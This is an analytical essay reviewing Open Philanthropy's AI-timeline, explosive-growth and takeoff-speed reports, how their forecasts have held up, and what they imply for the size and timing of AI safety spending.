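Two commenters disagreed about how far an argument that is weak but better than the alternatives should change anyone's mind. The one who defended the anchors thought a large change could be reasonable, since most people began with only vague opinions about timelines and a funder has to act on something. The other thought that if people can make a shaky argument for almost any date, hearing one for 2050 is hardly evidence for 2050, even if it is the most detailed argument available. On that view, Open Philanthropy's leaders would have been right to read the report with interest but not change their plans.

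### How the forecast has fared

Cotra was among the first to revise her forecast, in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. She moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from about 15% to 35%. She had adopted a somewhat lower bar for transformative AI, centred on systems that could automate AI research, and she thought short-horizon training was more likely to be enough. She attributed the change mostly to further thought and conversation rather than to events.

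Scott Alexander assessed the original report in February 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He argued that Cotra was right about most of the things her critics doubted. Progress had come largely from computation, measures of effective compute had remained useful, and she had roughly foreseen the growth in spending on data centres. But he no longer found a date in the 2050s plausible, and he mainly blamed Cotra and Davidson's assumption that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. Epoch AI later estimated the actual figure at about 200%, which means that efficiency tripled each year.

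Over a decade, growth of 30% a year multiplies efficiency by about 14, while tripling every year multiplies it by about 59,000.

Cotra had warned readers that she had "spent the least time" on this part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They compared image-recognition programs from 2012 to 2019 and found that the computation needed to match the 2012 winner, AlexNet, had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a halving time of two or three years instead, because she expected progress on a broad, poorly defined goal to be harder than progress on a single benchmark. Alexander says later research suggested that algorithms instead improve faster at difficult tasks, where researchers still have easy gains to find, and that AlexNet's task had become an easy one.

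The sources available to Cotra give some reason to doubt that she chose a cautious number because it led to a respectable date. The study's 16-month halving time amounts to growth of about 70% a year, so her forecast would still have been too slow if she had used that figure unchanged, and she knew of only one other systematic attempt to measure the trend. But she could also have reached an earlier date by changing other judgements, such as the weight on short horizons, as she did in her 2022 revision. We can't tell from the record whether a wish to sound reasonable influenced those judgements in 2020.

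Alexander's explanation may blame algorithms too much. He relied on a rerun of Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, which extends Cotra's framework to include AI systems' help with AI research. In *Takeoff speeds update*, Crox (2025) used Epoch AI's newer figures, under which effective compute grows about 12-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. At that rate, the company in the earlier example would reach the medium-horizon anchor in about 8 years instead of 25. Alexander reports that the corrected model gives 2030, but the new growth rates moved Crox's forecast only from 2040 to late 2034. To get to about 2030, Crox also had to assume that the systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, an assumption he found hard to support with data.

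The commenter who defended the anchors in reply to Yudkowsky instead argued that Cotra's dates were too late mainly because she had left out how much AI would speed up AI research before it became transformative. Alexander notes that Davidson's model, which included this effect, moved the median from 2053 to 2043. So the missing speed-up and the slow growth rates may each account for a good part of the error.

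The anchors made less difference than their critics expected. According to Alexander, the very high and very low anchors roughly cancel out, and keeping only the one for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the forecast. He also argues that the shortest horizons are no longer credible, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take a person seconds, and many that take hours, yet have not transformed the world. The tests he cites, by the research group METR, are weaker evidence than they look, because they measure how long a task takes a skilled person. Cotra's horizon instead measures how much data it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped, and a model might learn from short-horizon feedback and still be able to do long tasks.

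Some critics identified the weak point in advance. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the report's elaborate structure mostly restated an assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, and added in passing that the forecast for algorithms was based on very little research. Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, correctly predicted that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, although he had two more years of data. He also objected that her use of single values instead of ranges for important growth rates understated the model's uncertainty.

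Yudkowsky's record is mixed. He thought a new paradigm would upset the calculation, and Alexander sees no change since 2020 large enough to count as one. Developers did make large gains in 2024, though, by letting models compute for longer before they answer. Yudkowsky also argued that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something faster first, and Alexander thinks he was right to expect an earlier date. It is unclear how much earlier, because Yudkowsky declined to name particular years, which he called "cognitively harmful" in a passage from the 2021 essay that the forum commenter Martin Randall quotes.

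Transformative AI has not arrived, so all these verdicts compare Cotra's date with newer forecasts. Her growth rates can be checked, and they were wrong. Her median may still turn out to be closer than Crox's, whose estimate also depends on assumptions about how much computation full automation would take. Daniel Kokotajlo has built on Cotra's framework, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from his forecasting group, traces her method of estimating the training requirement through Davidson's takeoff model and a later one by Epoch AI. If the brain turns out to be a poor guide to that requirement, the models that kept her method will share the error, even if their other figures are better.

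## How did the growth and takeoff reports reach their conclusions?

Cotra's report defined transformative AI as AI that would make world output grow by about 20–30% a year. Most economic forecasts have growth staying near its recent rate or slowing down. If economists have good reasons for this, her estimate of about an 80% chance of transformative AI by 2100 is far too high. Davidson's (2021) summary for general readers, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, presents the growth research partly as a test of whether economics rules out her conclusion.

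A test like this is more likely to lower a forecast than to raise it. If Davidson had found that growth of 30% a year was close to impossible, Open Philanthropy would have had a strong reason to doubt the case for prioritizing AI. Finding no such obstacle would leave Cotra's estimate about the same.

### Why growth might speed up

Davidson called growth of more than 30% a year explosive, and the historical evidence on how likely it is conflicts. Income per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years without speeding up. But over the past 10,000 years, world economic growth has sped up, taking about 6,000 years to rise from 0.03% a year to 0.3% and then only a few hundred to reach 3%.

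Roodman's model, which fits a curve to the whole record, has a median date of 2043 for the first year of explosive growth. It also implies growth of about 7% in 2020, more than twice the actual rate. Davidson built a variant that starts from the actual rate, and its median date is 40 to 50 years later.

He put more weight on an explanation of past growth than on either trend. Before about 1880, new ideas such as better farming methods let the world feed more people, and more people had more ideas. Then families in richer countries began to have fewer children. New ideas still made people richer but no longer led to larger populations, so growth stopped accelerating. AI that could do people's jobs would restore the feedback between ideas and growth, because the proceeds of growth could buy more AI workers and researchers.

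Growth economists describe the production of ideas with an equation like this:

Δ*A* = *A*ᵠ × *X*

Here *A* is the level of technology, Δ*A* is how much it improves in a year, and *X* is the amount of research. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. Dividing both sides by *A* gives technology's growth rate, *X* / *A*¹⁻ᵠ. If φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find, and research has to keep increasing to sustain the same growth rate.

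Davidson took a pessimistic value of φ, −2.1, from a study of American research by Bloom and colleagues (2020). At that value, each time technology doubles, it takes about 8.6 times as much research (2³·¹) to keep improving it at the same percentage rate. If the number of human researchers grows by 1% a year, technology eventually grows by only about 0.3% a year. Davidson therefore expected that, without AI, growth would slow during the century as population growth slows.

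Suppose instead that AI systems do all the work, including research. Output is now *A* × *K*, where *K* is the stock of AI workers and their equipment. If the economy always reinvests the same share of its output, better technology makes each AI worker more productive and so pays for faster growth in their number. In an invented example, a technology level of 1 lets the stock grow by 10% a year, a level of 2 lets it grow by 20%, and so on. A fixed share of AI workers do research, φ is −2.1, and technology starts out growing by 2.4% a year. With continuously compounded rates, the economy develops like this:

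| Years from the start | Level of technology | Growth in AI workers | Growth in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 12% |
| 20 | 2 | 20% | 25% |
| 31 | 4 | 40% | 50% |
| 36 | 8 | 80% | 100% |

Ideas still get harder to find, as they do with human researchers, but the research workforce now grows fast enough to compensate. Output growth passes 30% a few years after the second row. Each doubling of the growth rate takes half as long as the one before, so the equations give infinite output in year 41. Critics cite this impossible result as a reason to distrust such models. Davidson replied that most theories work only within limits, and that this one could still describe a few decades of acceleration before the economy ran into physical constraints.

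The result depends on AI replacing nearly all human work. Davidson also examined a version in which people keep part of the work and the supply of land is fixed. With φ at about −2, growth then accelerates only if the share of income going to owners of machines and other capital rises from about 40% today to above 75%. He thought this unlikely within a couple of decades but possible by 2100.

### The objections and the odds

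One objection is that some essential task might resist automation. Davidson gave the example of a cheese sandwich. If machines make the bread and cheese almost instantly but a person still has to assemble them, sandwiches can't be made faster than the person works. Aghion and colleagues (2017) built a model of the whole economy on this principle, and the model explains why a century of automation hasn't made growth accelerate.

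Davidson accepted that AI could automate a lot without causing explosive growth. But he thought firms might reorganise their work to avoid the bottleneck, and growth could be very fast before the bottleneck mattered. For example, if carers must be human, care will eventually absorb most spending, but other industries could expand enormously before then. Whether that is enough for growth of 30% depends on how quickly the other tasks are automated, which he could not say.

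The difficulty of finding ideas is a more serious objection than the basic model suggests. Aghion and colleagues also considered an economy where AI does all the research but people still produce the goods, and found that growth slows down if φ is below zero. Davidson's main reply was that working out how to automate a task is itself research, so AI that could do all research would probably soon automate production too. He also noted that φ appears to be about 0.8 for computer hardware and 0.85 for machine-learning software, so progress might be much easier to sustain in the industries that make AI than in the economy as a whole.

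Physical limits must eventually stop the acceleration, but Davidson argued that an economy with fully automated production could keep growing quickly even after technology reached its ceiling, by building more machines. He also doubted that the ceiling was close, because no essential task had yet permanently stopped overall productivity growth. He had less to say about practical limits such as regulation, mining and slow physical experiments. He gave about a 25% chance that an unforeseen bottleneck would prevent explosive growth, and admitted that he had done very little research on the question.

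Economic data from the time also counted against rapid change. The economist William Nordhaus had proposed seven tests of whether information technology was leading to explosive growth. In American data up to 2014, five showed no movement towards it, and the other two showed movement so slow that explosive growth would not arrive until about 2100. As a result, Davidson lowered his probability of explosive growth by 2040 but barely changed it for 2050 to 2100. His growth research therefore gave little support for transformative AI within the 20-year window that mattered most to Karnofsky.

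The growth experts in the largest recent survey were much more sceptical. They all thought it 90% likely that growth in income per person would average below 5% a year up to 2100, and Davidson reckoned that their answers implied well under a 1% chance of explosive growth. He gave their view limited weight because the questions did not mention AI or growth before 1900, and the experts rated their own expertise at only six out of ten. Open Philanthropy also asked economists to review the report. One of them, Benjamin Jones, described it as balanced in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*.

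Davidson concluded that the probability of explosive growth this century is more than 10%. He multiplied a chance of at least 30% that AI becomes capable enough in time by a chance of at least one in three that explosive growth follows. In an appendix, he calculated a bolder estimate of about 30% in two steps.

He first estimated a 45% chance that by 2080 AI could do any job that a person can do remotely. He gave 70% of the weight to Cotra's framework, which he read as implying a 50% chance, 15% to surveys of AI researchers, which gave 45%, and 15% to his own earlier timelines report, which gave 15%. The weighted average is 44%. He then estimated a 60% chance that such AI would cause explosive growth, by multiplying an 80% chance that it tends to do so by a 75% chance that no unforeseen bottleneck prevents it. Multiplying 45% by 60% gives 27%, and he added a little for explosive growth from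 other causes.

About four-fifths of the 44% comes from Cotra's framework, so the growth report was independent evidence only about what might happen to the economy after AI arrived, not about when it would arrive. Davidson warned that on a different day he might have said 15% or 60% instead of 30%.

### The gap between useful AI and full automation

The takeoff report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), applies a similar feedback loop to AI development. Cotra had projected steady trends in algorithms, hardware and spending. Davidson asked how those trends would change once AI began doing some of the work behind them.

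He started with the difference in difficulty between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. He weighted tasks by their economic value in 2020, so 20% corresponds to roughly $10 trillion of extra output a year. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from using AI for the task and could adapt their work to it within a year if they made it a priority. He called the difference the effective FLOP gap:

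gap = effective compute needed to train AI for 100% of tasks / effective compute needed to train AI for 20% of tasks

Davidson's best guess for the gap was a factor of 10,000, but he thought anything from 10 to 100 million was plausible because the evidence was weak and inconsistent. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 with about 300 times as much computation as GPT-2. After using both language models, Davidson guessed that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size, or a factor of about 90,000. Comparing human brains suggested a smaller gap. In people, a brain 10% larger goes with about five more IQ points, and if that pattern held far outside the human range, a brain ten times larger would gain about 120. Training an artificial network ten times larger might take 100 times as much computation.

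Other arguments concerned the gap between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them. If firms find it hard to reorganise a job around a machine that can do only part of it, AI might not be useful for 20% of tasks until it could do nearly all of them, which would make the gap narrower. But AI may be far better than people at some tasks and hopeless at others, which would make the gap wider.

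### How AI crosses the gap

Effective compute in the largest training run is the product of three quantities:

effective compute = quality of algorithms × computation per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson assumed that investment would grow much faster once AI could readily automate 6% of tasks, because the world would then recognize AI's economic potential. After that, the share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run would triple each year until it reached a limit, and world spending on AI chips would double about every three years. Companies and governments would also hire more researchers to improve chips and algorithms.

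With this investment but no help from AI, effective compute would at first grow about fivefold a year, then slow to about 2.5-fold once developers could no longer devote a larger share of chips to one training run. At an average of about threefold a year, crossing a 10,000-fold gap would take around eight years. A more detailed simulation with extra bottlenecks gave about 12 years.

AI's contribution to research then cuts the 12 years to about five. Suppose AI can do half the tasks in a research project. People can concentrate on the other half, so they get at least twice as much done. The AI systems can also do their own half much more thoroughly than people would have, since developers can run many copies. How much this helps depends on how far good work on some tasks can make up for limited work on others. Davidson's formula for the immediate speed-up when AI automates a fraction *x* of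 tasks is

between 1 / (1 − *x*) and 1 / (1 − *x*)³.

Research goes 1.25 to 2 times as fast with 20% of tasks automated, 2 to 8 times as fast with 50%, and 4 to 64 times as fast with 75%. He also thought AI research might be easier to automate than the rest of the economy. For example, AI might do 40% of research tasks by the time it can do 20% of tasks elsewhere, which would make research 1.7 to 4.6 times as fast.

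Better algorithms and chips then increase effective compute, which allows AI to automate more tasks, and the simulation repeats the calculation for the next period. Diminishing returns hold the process back, because each improvement makes the next one harder to find. A shortage of computing power for experiments also holds it back, and extra AI researchers can't entirely make up for that shortage.

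The upper end of the speed-up formula involves a lot of guesswork. The exponent of 3 comes from Davidson's estimate of how strongly the remaining human tasks would limit output, and he described the evidence for that estimate as only weakly relevant. With an exponent of 2, the maximum speed-up at 75% automation would be 16 times rather than 64 times.

### How long takeoff lasts and when it ends

Davidson ran 10,000 simulations, each with different values for the uncertain inputs. He then adjusted the results by judgement. He thought the model gave too little chance to a sudden jump in capabilities, but also ignored ordinary delays such as collecting data, deploying new systems and moving researchers to new work. The results, in years from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, were:

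| Chance that takeoff is at least this fast | Simulations | Davidson's own view |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |
| 20% | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
| 50% | 2.9 years | 3 years |
| 80% | 7.6 years | 10 years |
| 90% | 12.5 years | 20 years |

These figures describe what AI could do if there were enough copies and people chose to use them, so actual effects on the economy might come later. Davidson also expected AI far more capable than people to follow full automation within about a year, unless developers deliberately slowed down. In the Astral Codex Ten post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, which would be continuous but still terrifying.

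The simulations gave a 10% chance of full automation by 2029, a 50% chance by 2043 and an 80% chance by 2070. A straight line between the first two points gives about 30% by 2036, compared with nearly 20% on Cotra's original curve for transformative AI, which is a less demanding milestone. Of the four reports, the takeoff report therefore gave the estimate furthest above the 10% that Karnofsky had used in 2016.

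The most influential input was the computation needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task. Davidson took this from Cotra's brain-based estimates, with a median of about 10³⁶ FLOP using 2020 algorithms. When he reran the simulations with a median of about 10³¹, full automation came around 2033 and takeoff took 1.7 years. If AI is easier to build, the gap can't be as wide, and developers reach it while they can still greatly increase the share of the world's chips used in a single training run.

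The size of the gap was the next most important input. If the computation needed for full automation stays the same, a wider gap means that AI can do 20% of tasks with less computation, and so sooner. Takeoff then lasts longer, but full automation arrives sooner because AI starts helping with research earlier. Other important inputs include how much doubling the number of researchers speeds up their work, and how quickly improvements to algorithms get harder to find.

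### What the model corrected

Davidson's median was ten years earlier than Cotra's, mainly because he counted the help that AI could give before it became transformative. In a comparison using his best guesses, he found that early AI's effects on research and the economy brought the date forward by about six years, and faster growth in training spending by about two. Other changes made his dates later. He also allowed for systems that make up for less training by thinking longer about each problem, which brought his best-guess date forward by about five years. He cited an OpenAI result in which generating 100 answers to a maths problem and choosing the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson's model, unlike Cotra's, had therefore allowed for the gains that developers got from longer thinking in 2024.

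He kept one of Cotra's weakest assumptions. Most measurements suggested that algorithms doubled in efficiency every one to two years, but he followed her in assuming two and a half years for the algorithms that mattered most. He called this conservative and estimated that a faster rate would bring full automation two to five years closer. Yet when discussing what would happen after full automation, he wrote in the same report that algorithms were already doubling in efficiency about once a year. He therefore used a slower rate to estimate his median date than to argue that far more capable AI would follow quickly.

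Davidson also gave an argument against his own conclusion. Computers took decades to go from beginner to champion level in chess, Go and draughts, so it would be surprising for AI to surpass people in most economically valuable work in under ten years. He suggested that the gap between the least capable paid professional and the best might be much smaller, and that investment in game-playing programs had grown more slowly. He considered the question unresolved and very important. The model also leaves out the supply of training data, and a shortage could cause delays that extra computation would not fix.

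Later estimates of growth in effective compute point to a faster takeoff. At the 12-fold annual growth that Crox used in his 2025 update, developers would cross a 10,000-fold gap in effective compute in under four years, even without any additional speed-up from AI. That is less than half as long as in Davidson's simple calculation. But part of that growth comes from rising spending on training, which can't keep rising at the same pace indefinitely.

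The 12-fold figure combines any help from AI with the effects of more researchers, chips and money, so it doesn't test Davidson's assumption about how much AI speeds up AI research. If the systems of 2024 could automate about 2.5% of research tasks, as Crox assumed, Davidson's formula implies that research would have gone only 3–8% faster, too little to detect in rough estimates of algorithmic progress. At 20% automation, the formula implies a speed-up of 25–100%, which should be much easier to detect if researchers can also measure what share of tasks AI is doing.

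## What change in spending would the reports' conclusions imply?

The four reports do not all imply the same budget. Davidson's forecast, based on the record of failure to build artificial general intelligence so far, gives an 8% chance of it by 2036. Cotra gave a 12–15% chance of transformative AI by then, and a straight line through the takeoff simulations gives about 30% for full automation of cognitive work. The growth report is more about the stakes than the date. Davidson chose 2036 partly so that readers could compare his result with Karnofsky's 2016 estimate of at least 10%. That estimate is also a convenient baseline for the other reports, although their milestones differ.

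To turn these percentages into dollars, a leader would also have needed to estimate how much more good a grant does if AI comes soon than if it comes late.

### From a probability to a budget

Suppose a dollar spent on AI safety today does 10 units of good if transformative AI arrives by 2036 and 1 unit if it arrives later. These are invented values, but a gap in that direction is plausible. If AI comes soon, today's work has less time to go out of date, and fewer other people will have worked on the problem. If *p* is the chance of arrival by 2036, the expected value of the dollar is

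10*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 9*p*.

Suppose also that the funding bar is 1.5. The dollar clears it once *p* is above 0.5/9, or about 5.6%. At Karnofsky's 10% the dollar is worth 1.9. At 18%, the top of the range Davidson found plausible, it is worth 2.62. Both values are above the bar, so a committee that only had to decide whether to fund AI safety would make the same decision in either case. (Another large funder, the FTX Future Fund, later published probabilities at which it would change its own plans.)

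At the bottom of Davidson's range, 1%, the dollar is worth only 1.09, which is too little to justify spending it. But he argued that, without other kinds of evidence, anyone whose estimate was below about 5% would have to believe that general intelligence was always likely to take hundreds or thousands of years to develop. In this example, almost nobody without that belief would have had a reason to stop funding the field.

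The best budget is more sensitive to the forecast. Funders try to make their best grants first, so each extra dollar does a little less good. Suppose doubling spending halves the value of the next dollar. The funder should spend until the next dollar is worth 1.5, which makes the best budget proportional to the expected value above. When that value rises from 1.9 to 2.62, the best budget grows by 38%, for example from $100 million a year to $138 million.

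The increase is larger if good grants run out more slowly. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) guess that doubling a year's spending on research produces 1.23 times as much progress. If they are right, the best budget grows by 58%.

It also depends on the two invented values. The table keeps the bar at 1.5 and again assumes that doubling spending halves the value of the next dollar:

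| Value if AI comes soon / late | Dollar clears the bar if *p* is | Value at 10% | Value at 18% | Change in best budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 1 | above 0.5% | 10.9 | 18.8 | +73% |
| 10 / 1 | above 5.6% | 1.9 | 2.62 | +38% |
| 3 / 1 | above 25% | 1.2 | 1.36 | +13% |
| 1 / 3 | below 75% | 2.8 | 2.64 | −6% |

The increase can't exceed 80% under these assumptions. Even if grants were worthless unless AI came soon, their value would rise only in proportion to *p*, which increases by 80%, from 10% to 18%. In the last row, money does more good if AI comes late, so a shorter timeline reduces the best budget.

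### What each report implies

With values of 10 and 1 and a starting point of 10%, the reports imply roughly the following changes. The peak dates assume that transformative AI arrives at each report's median date and, following Cotra, that the best opportunities come five to ten years earlier.

| Report | Chance by 2036 | Level | Pace | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-informative priors | 8% | −9% | Fairly even, with no clear peak | Larger share for quick projects |
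| Biological anchors | 12–15% | +9% to +24% | Peak around 2045–2050 | Room for slow projects, such as training researchers |
| Explosive growth | No new estimate | Higher for people who had doubted the stakes | Mostly before growth speeds up | Little change |
| Takeoff speeds | About 30% | +95% | Peak around 2033–2038 | Work that will be ready before takeoff begins |

Davidson's 8% would justify a slightly smaller budget only if leaders adopted it as their own forecast, but he meant it as a starting point that did not account for the field's technical progress. Karnofsky's advisers had studied that progress, so they had some reason to keep a different estimate.

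Davidson gave 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, so two-fifths of his probability for this century falls before 2036, compared with about a fifth of Cotra's. A funder who believed Davidson rather than Cotra would therefore spend less on AI safety in total but put a larger share into work that produces results within about 15 years. This is a weak reason to rearrange a portfolio, though, because Davidson called his empirical assumptions about the years after 2036 crude.

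Cotra's report could be a reason to spend more or less, depending on what the reader believed beforehand. It was a reason to spend more for someone who started from Karnofsky's 10%. But Karnofsky had deliberately stated that figure cautiously, and Cotra told 80,000 Hours that several colleagues' best guesses were higher than her result. Her own had been 20% or 25%. In the example, someone who moves from 20% to 12%, or from 25% to 15%, should cut the budget by a little over a quarter. We can't judge whether spending moved in the direction the report implied without knowing which number the leaders had been using.

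Cotra's research also led her to expect that AI would change the world well before it became fully transformative. She thought early systems would probably fail visibly, which would draw in more people who shared Open Philanthropy's worries and ease its shortage of grantees. She also thought AI safety might become a major political issue, like climate change, and that people in the field might have to think harder about how they addressed the public. On this view, a funder should expect to find more good grants later and should put some money into policy and communication now.

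Open Philanthropy's growth report found no good economic reason to dismiss the possibility of transformative AI this century. Suppose a leader had thought there was a 50% chance that some economic obstacle would prevent AI from having such a large effect, and lowered this to 25% after reading the report. The chance that no obstacle prevents it would rise from 50% to 75%. Every grant whose value depends on that effect would then be worth 50% more, and the best budget would grow by 50%, even if the leader still expected transformative AI at the same date. But Karnofsky had assumed from the start that AI's effect would be on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. If he had no doubts about economic obstacles, the report gave him little reason to spend more.

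Cotra thought that once the economy was doubling every two or three years, plans made on a human timescale would matter much less, which favours spending before then. But faster growth might increase the return on savings, which is a reason to wait.

The takeoff report makes the strongest case for a larger budget. If AI takes about three years to go from doing 20% of cognitive tasks to doing all of them, a ten-year training programme has to start long before takeoff. A funder might instead wait until AI could do 20% of tasks and then spend heavily, but this works only if staff can find good uses for the money within three years. Full automation is also a more demanding milestone than transformative AI, so the chance of transformative AI by 2036 would be higher than the chance of full automation by then.

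### When shorter timelines make money less useful

Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, a rough research note, separates the probability of a timeline from how much good someone could do if it came true. It compares scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

The note favours focusing on the 2027 scenario for experienced researchers who can start at once on preventing AI from taking control from people, but on the 2035 scenario for funders. It is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well without time to train researchers and build organisations. If progress is slower, funders may also have time to pay for AI systems that work as safety researchers, and they could hire far more of these systems than people. A leader who came to expect AI very soon could therefore reasonably put more staff time into the problem without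 spending much more money.

This was less of a concern when Open Philanthropy published the four reports. Forethought estimates that this kind of work is most useful two to ten years before AI arrives, and that money is most useful towards the ten-year end. In 2021, that end of the range meant AI arriving around 2030. Moving the expected date from 2055 to 2043 would have brought it closer to the range.

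The effects on how spending is divided are easier to predict. Outreach to school and university students and support for junior politicians who might later hold important offices are worth much less if AI comes in 2027. Building up AI safety research in China is also worth less if AI comes soon, because it takes a long time and China is more likely to lead in AI if progress is slow. Detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques are most useful if AI comes soon.

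### Spending now or investing for later

A funder that changes its estimate of when AI will arrive can also move spending between years. Money spent now starts to produce research immediately, while money left invested grows and can pay for more research later, provided AI hasn't arrived by then.

Cook and Corlouer modelled this choice for a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI safety. The simplest version has two equations:

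change in money per year = *r* × money − spending

change in research per year = spending⁰·³

Here *r* is the return on investments. The chance that AI goes well depends on how much research exists when it arrives. This relationship follows an S-shaped curve, so the first gains in research help little, the next help a lot, and the last help little again. The best spending schedule gives the highest chance of success, averaged over AI's possible arrival dates.

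With an exponent of 0.3, the same money produces less research when it is spent faster. If we measure spending in millions of dollars, $10 million a year for ten years produces about 20 units of research, but $100 million in one year produces only about 4. A funder who expects AI late can avoid this waste by spreading the money out, but one who expects AI soon has to accept it.

The full model adds spending on influence over AI developers, which becomes more expensive as others compete for it. These are the best average shares of the funder's capital to spend each year from 2022 to 2030, with ranges where the article gives more than one figure:

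| Chance of success if AI arrived immediately | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (easy) | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| 10% (medium) | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| 4% (hard) | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% a year. By their reckoning, even someone who expected AI in 2050 should have spent more. So a rise in spending after 2020 could have been good policy even if timelines hadn't changed.

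Cotra's median of about 2055 is slightly later than the table's last column, and the takeoff report's 2043 falls between the last two columns. At medium difficulty, moving the median from 2050 to 2040 raises the best rate only from 10% to 12%. The rate rises much more with a median of 2030, but that is much earlier than any of the four reports' central estimates.

The difficulty of making AI safe can reverse the effect of a shorter timeline on spending. In one of their cases, there is almost no chance of success if AI arrives now, but further research would eventually help a lot. The best plan is then to save money even if the median estimate for AI's arrival is 2030, in the hope that it arrives late enough for the savings to matter.

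These rates are rough. The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook wrote that he had spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". When he drew the inputs at random from wide ranges, the best constant rate was only 4–6% a year, much closer to the estimate of actual spending. The model also leaves out most research that other people pay for, which its authors considered its biggest weakness. More than half of the $32.3 billion they counted in donors' fortunes belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed the month after they published.

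In another model, from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best spending rate is also higher when timelines are short, but it never exceeds 5% a year. The best amount to spend differs up to sevenfold between the two models.

They also don't settle when spending should peak. Cook and Corlouer's alternative model puts the heaviest spending after the date when AI is most likely to arrive, whereas Cotra expected the best opportunities to come before that date. A reader of the forum version, *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, asked whether this result was a reason to reject the model. Waiting makes sense in the model because resources grow faster than the probability of AI arriving declines. For example, at 20% growth a year, waiting four years roughly doubles the money.

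### The value of the last dollar

Open Philanthropy's staff approached timing by starting from the last dollar the organisation will ever give away. Cotra explained to 80,000 Hours that if each extra dollar does less good than the one before, that last dollar should do the least good, and spending a dollar today means giving up the last one. The value of the last dollar therefore sets the funding bar, which is 1.5 in the worked example.

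For global poverty, the staff had a natural minimum for how much good each dollar should do. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to extremely poor people, could give away all of Open Philanthropy's money without running out of recipients. The recipients are about 100 times poorer than the average American, so the staff estimated that a dollar did about 100 times as much good for them. A colleague of Cotra's was modelling how quickly to spend on near-termist causes. If savings grow and good opportunities disappear at constant rates, the best plan is to give away a constant fraction of the money each year.

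Cotra looked for a long-termist equivalent of GiveDirectly. She chose faster vaccine and antiviral development because biotechnology is expensive and has plenty of researchers, whereas it was unclear whether the tiny field of AI safety could use large sums of money. She assumed that the world would eventually learn to respond to a new pathogen within weeks, and that extra funding might bring this forward by several months or a year. The benefit was avoiding a share of the extinction risk from pandemics during that time. Her result of $200 trillion per world saved equals $20 billion per 0.01 percentage point reduction in extinction risk.

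That calculation did not use AI timelines. But Cotra had begun a second estimate that used her timelines report and a hypothetical split of the money among about ten AI projects. Her forecast could therefore affect the bar, and through it grants for other long-termist causes as well as AI.

A change in the bar could cancel the effect of a shorter timeline or strengthen it. Suppose again that the chance of AI by 2036 rises from 10% to 18%. If the last dollar also goes to AI safety, and is spent early enough to help whether or not AI arrives by 2036, its value rises by 38%, as it does for today's grants. The bar then rises from 1.5 to 2.07, and the best budget stays the same. If Open Philanthropy instead planned to spend its last dollar after 2036, and that dollar would be useless once AI had arrived, the bar would fall from 1.5 to 1.37 and the best budget would grow by 51%.

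### What to look for in the spending record

Continued funding for AI safety is not evidence that the reports had any influence, because every report's central estimate exceeds the threshold in the worked example. A modest rise isn't much better evidence. On a budget of $100 million a year, a 38% increase would be $38 million, which is less than a single grant the size of CSET's.

If spending rose severalfold, the forecasts are unlikely to be the main reason. Even tripling the chance of AI by 2036, from 10% to 30%, doesn't quite double the best budget in the example. A report could still have persuaded leaders to correct years of underspending, but if Cook and Corlouer were right, that correction was justified even without a new forecast of when AI would arrive.

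AI safety's share of long-termist spending is better evidence of the reports' influence than the total spent on AI safety. Richer donors or a larger staff would probably increase spending on pandemic prevention too, while a timelines report gives a specific reason to favour AI. If AI's share rose soon after leaders saw an earlier forecast than they expected, that would be some evidence that the report influenced spending, although visible progress in AI could have had the same effect.

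Cotra's report is a better test of influence because some of her colleagues had expected AI sooner than she did. If they persuaded Open Philanthropy to save more for the 2040s after reading her draft, that would be strong evidence that the report influenced them, since people who already want to expand a programme rarely hold money back. If they pressed for faster spending instead, they were probably acting on something other than her forecast.

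If the takeoff report influenced spending, one sign would be a later shift from student outreach towards projects that could finish before the mid-2030s. The size of the shift would depend on how the money was already allocated, and some staff have said that scenarios with short timelines already motivated many grants.

While good grants were scarce, leaders who believed the forecasts would first have hired more grantmakers, invited proposals and helped to start new organisations. If leaders wrote down their reasons at the time, these changes could be evidence of the reports' influence a year or more before annual spending rose.

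## How much did Open Philanthropy spend on AI safety each year?

Open Philanthropy's AI safety commitments grew from about $1 million in 2015 to an expected total of more than $1 billion in 2026. A commitment is a grant counted in full when the funder approves it, even if the grantee receives the money over several years.

The years in between are hard to compare because people have counted different things. Most figures up to 2023 come from Open Philanthropy's public database, which sorts grants into focus areas such as "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". The figures from 2024 onwards are Coefficient Giving's own totals for technical safety research, security and fieldbuilding (training people to work on AI safety and supporting the organisations they join).

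| Year | Commitments | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2021 in total | About $215 million, at 2020 prices | The whole AI focus area |
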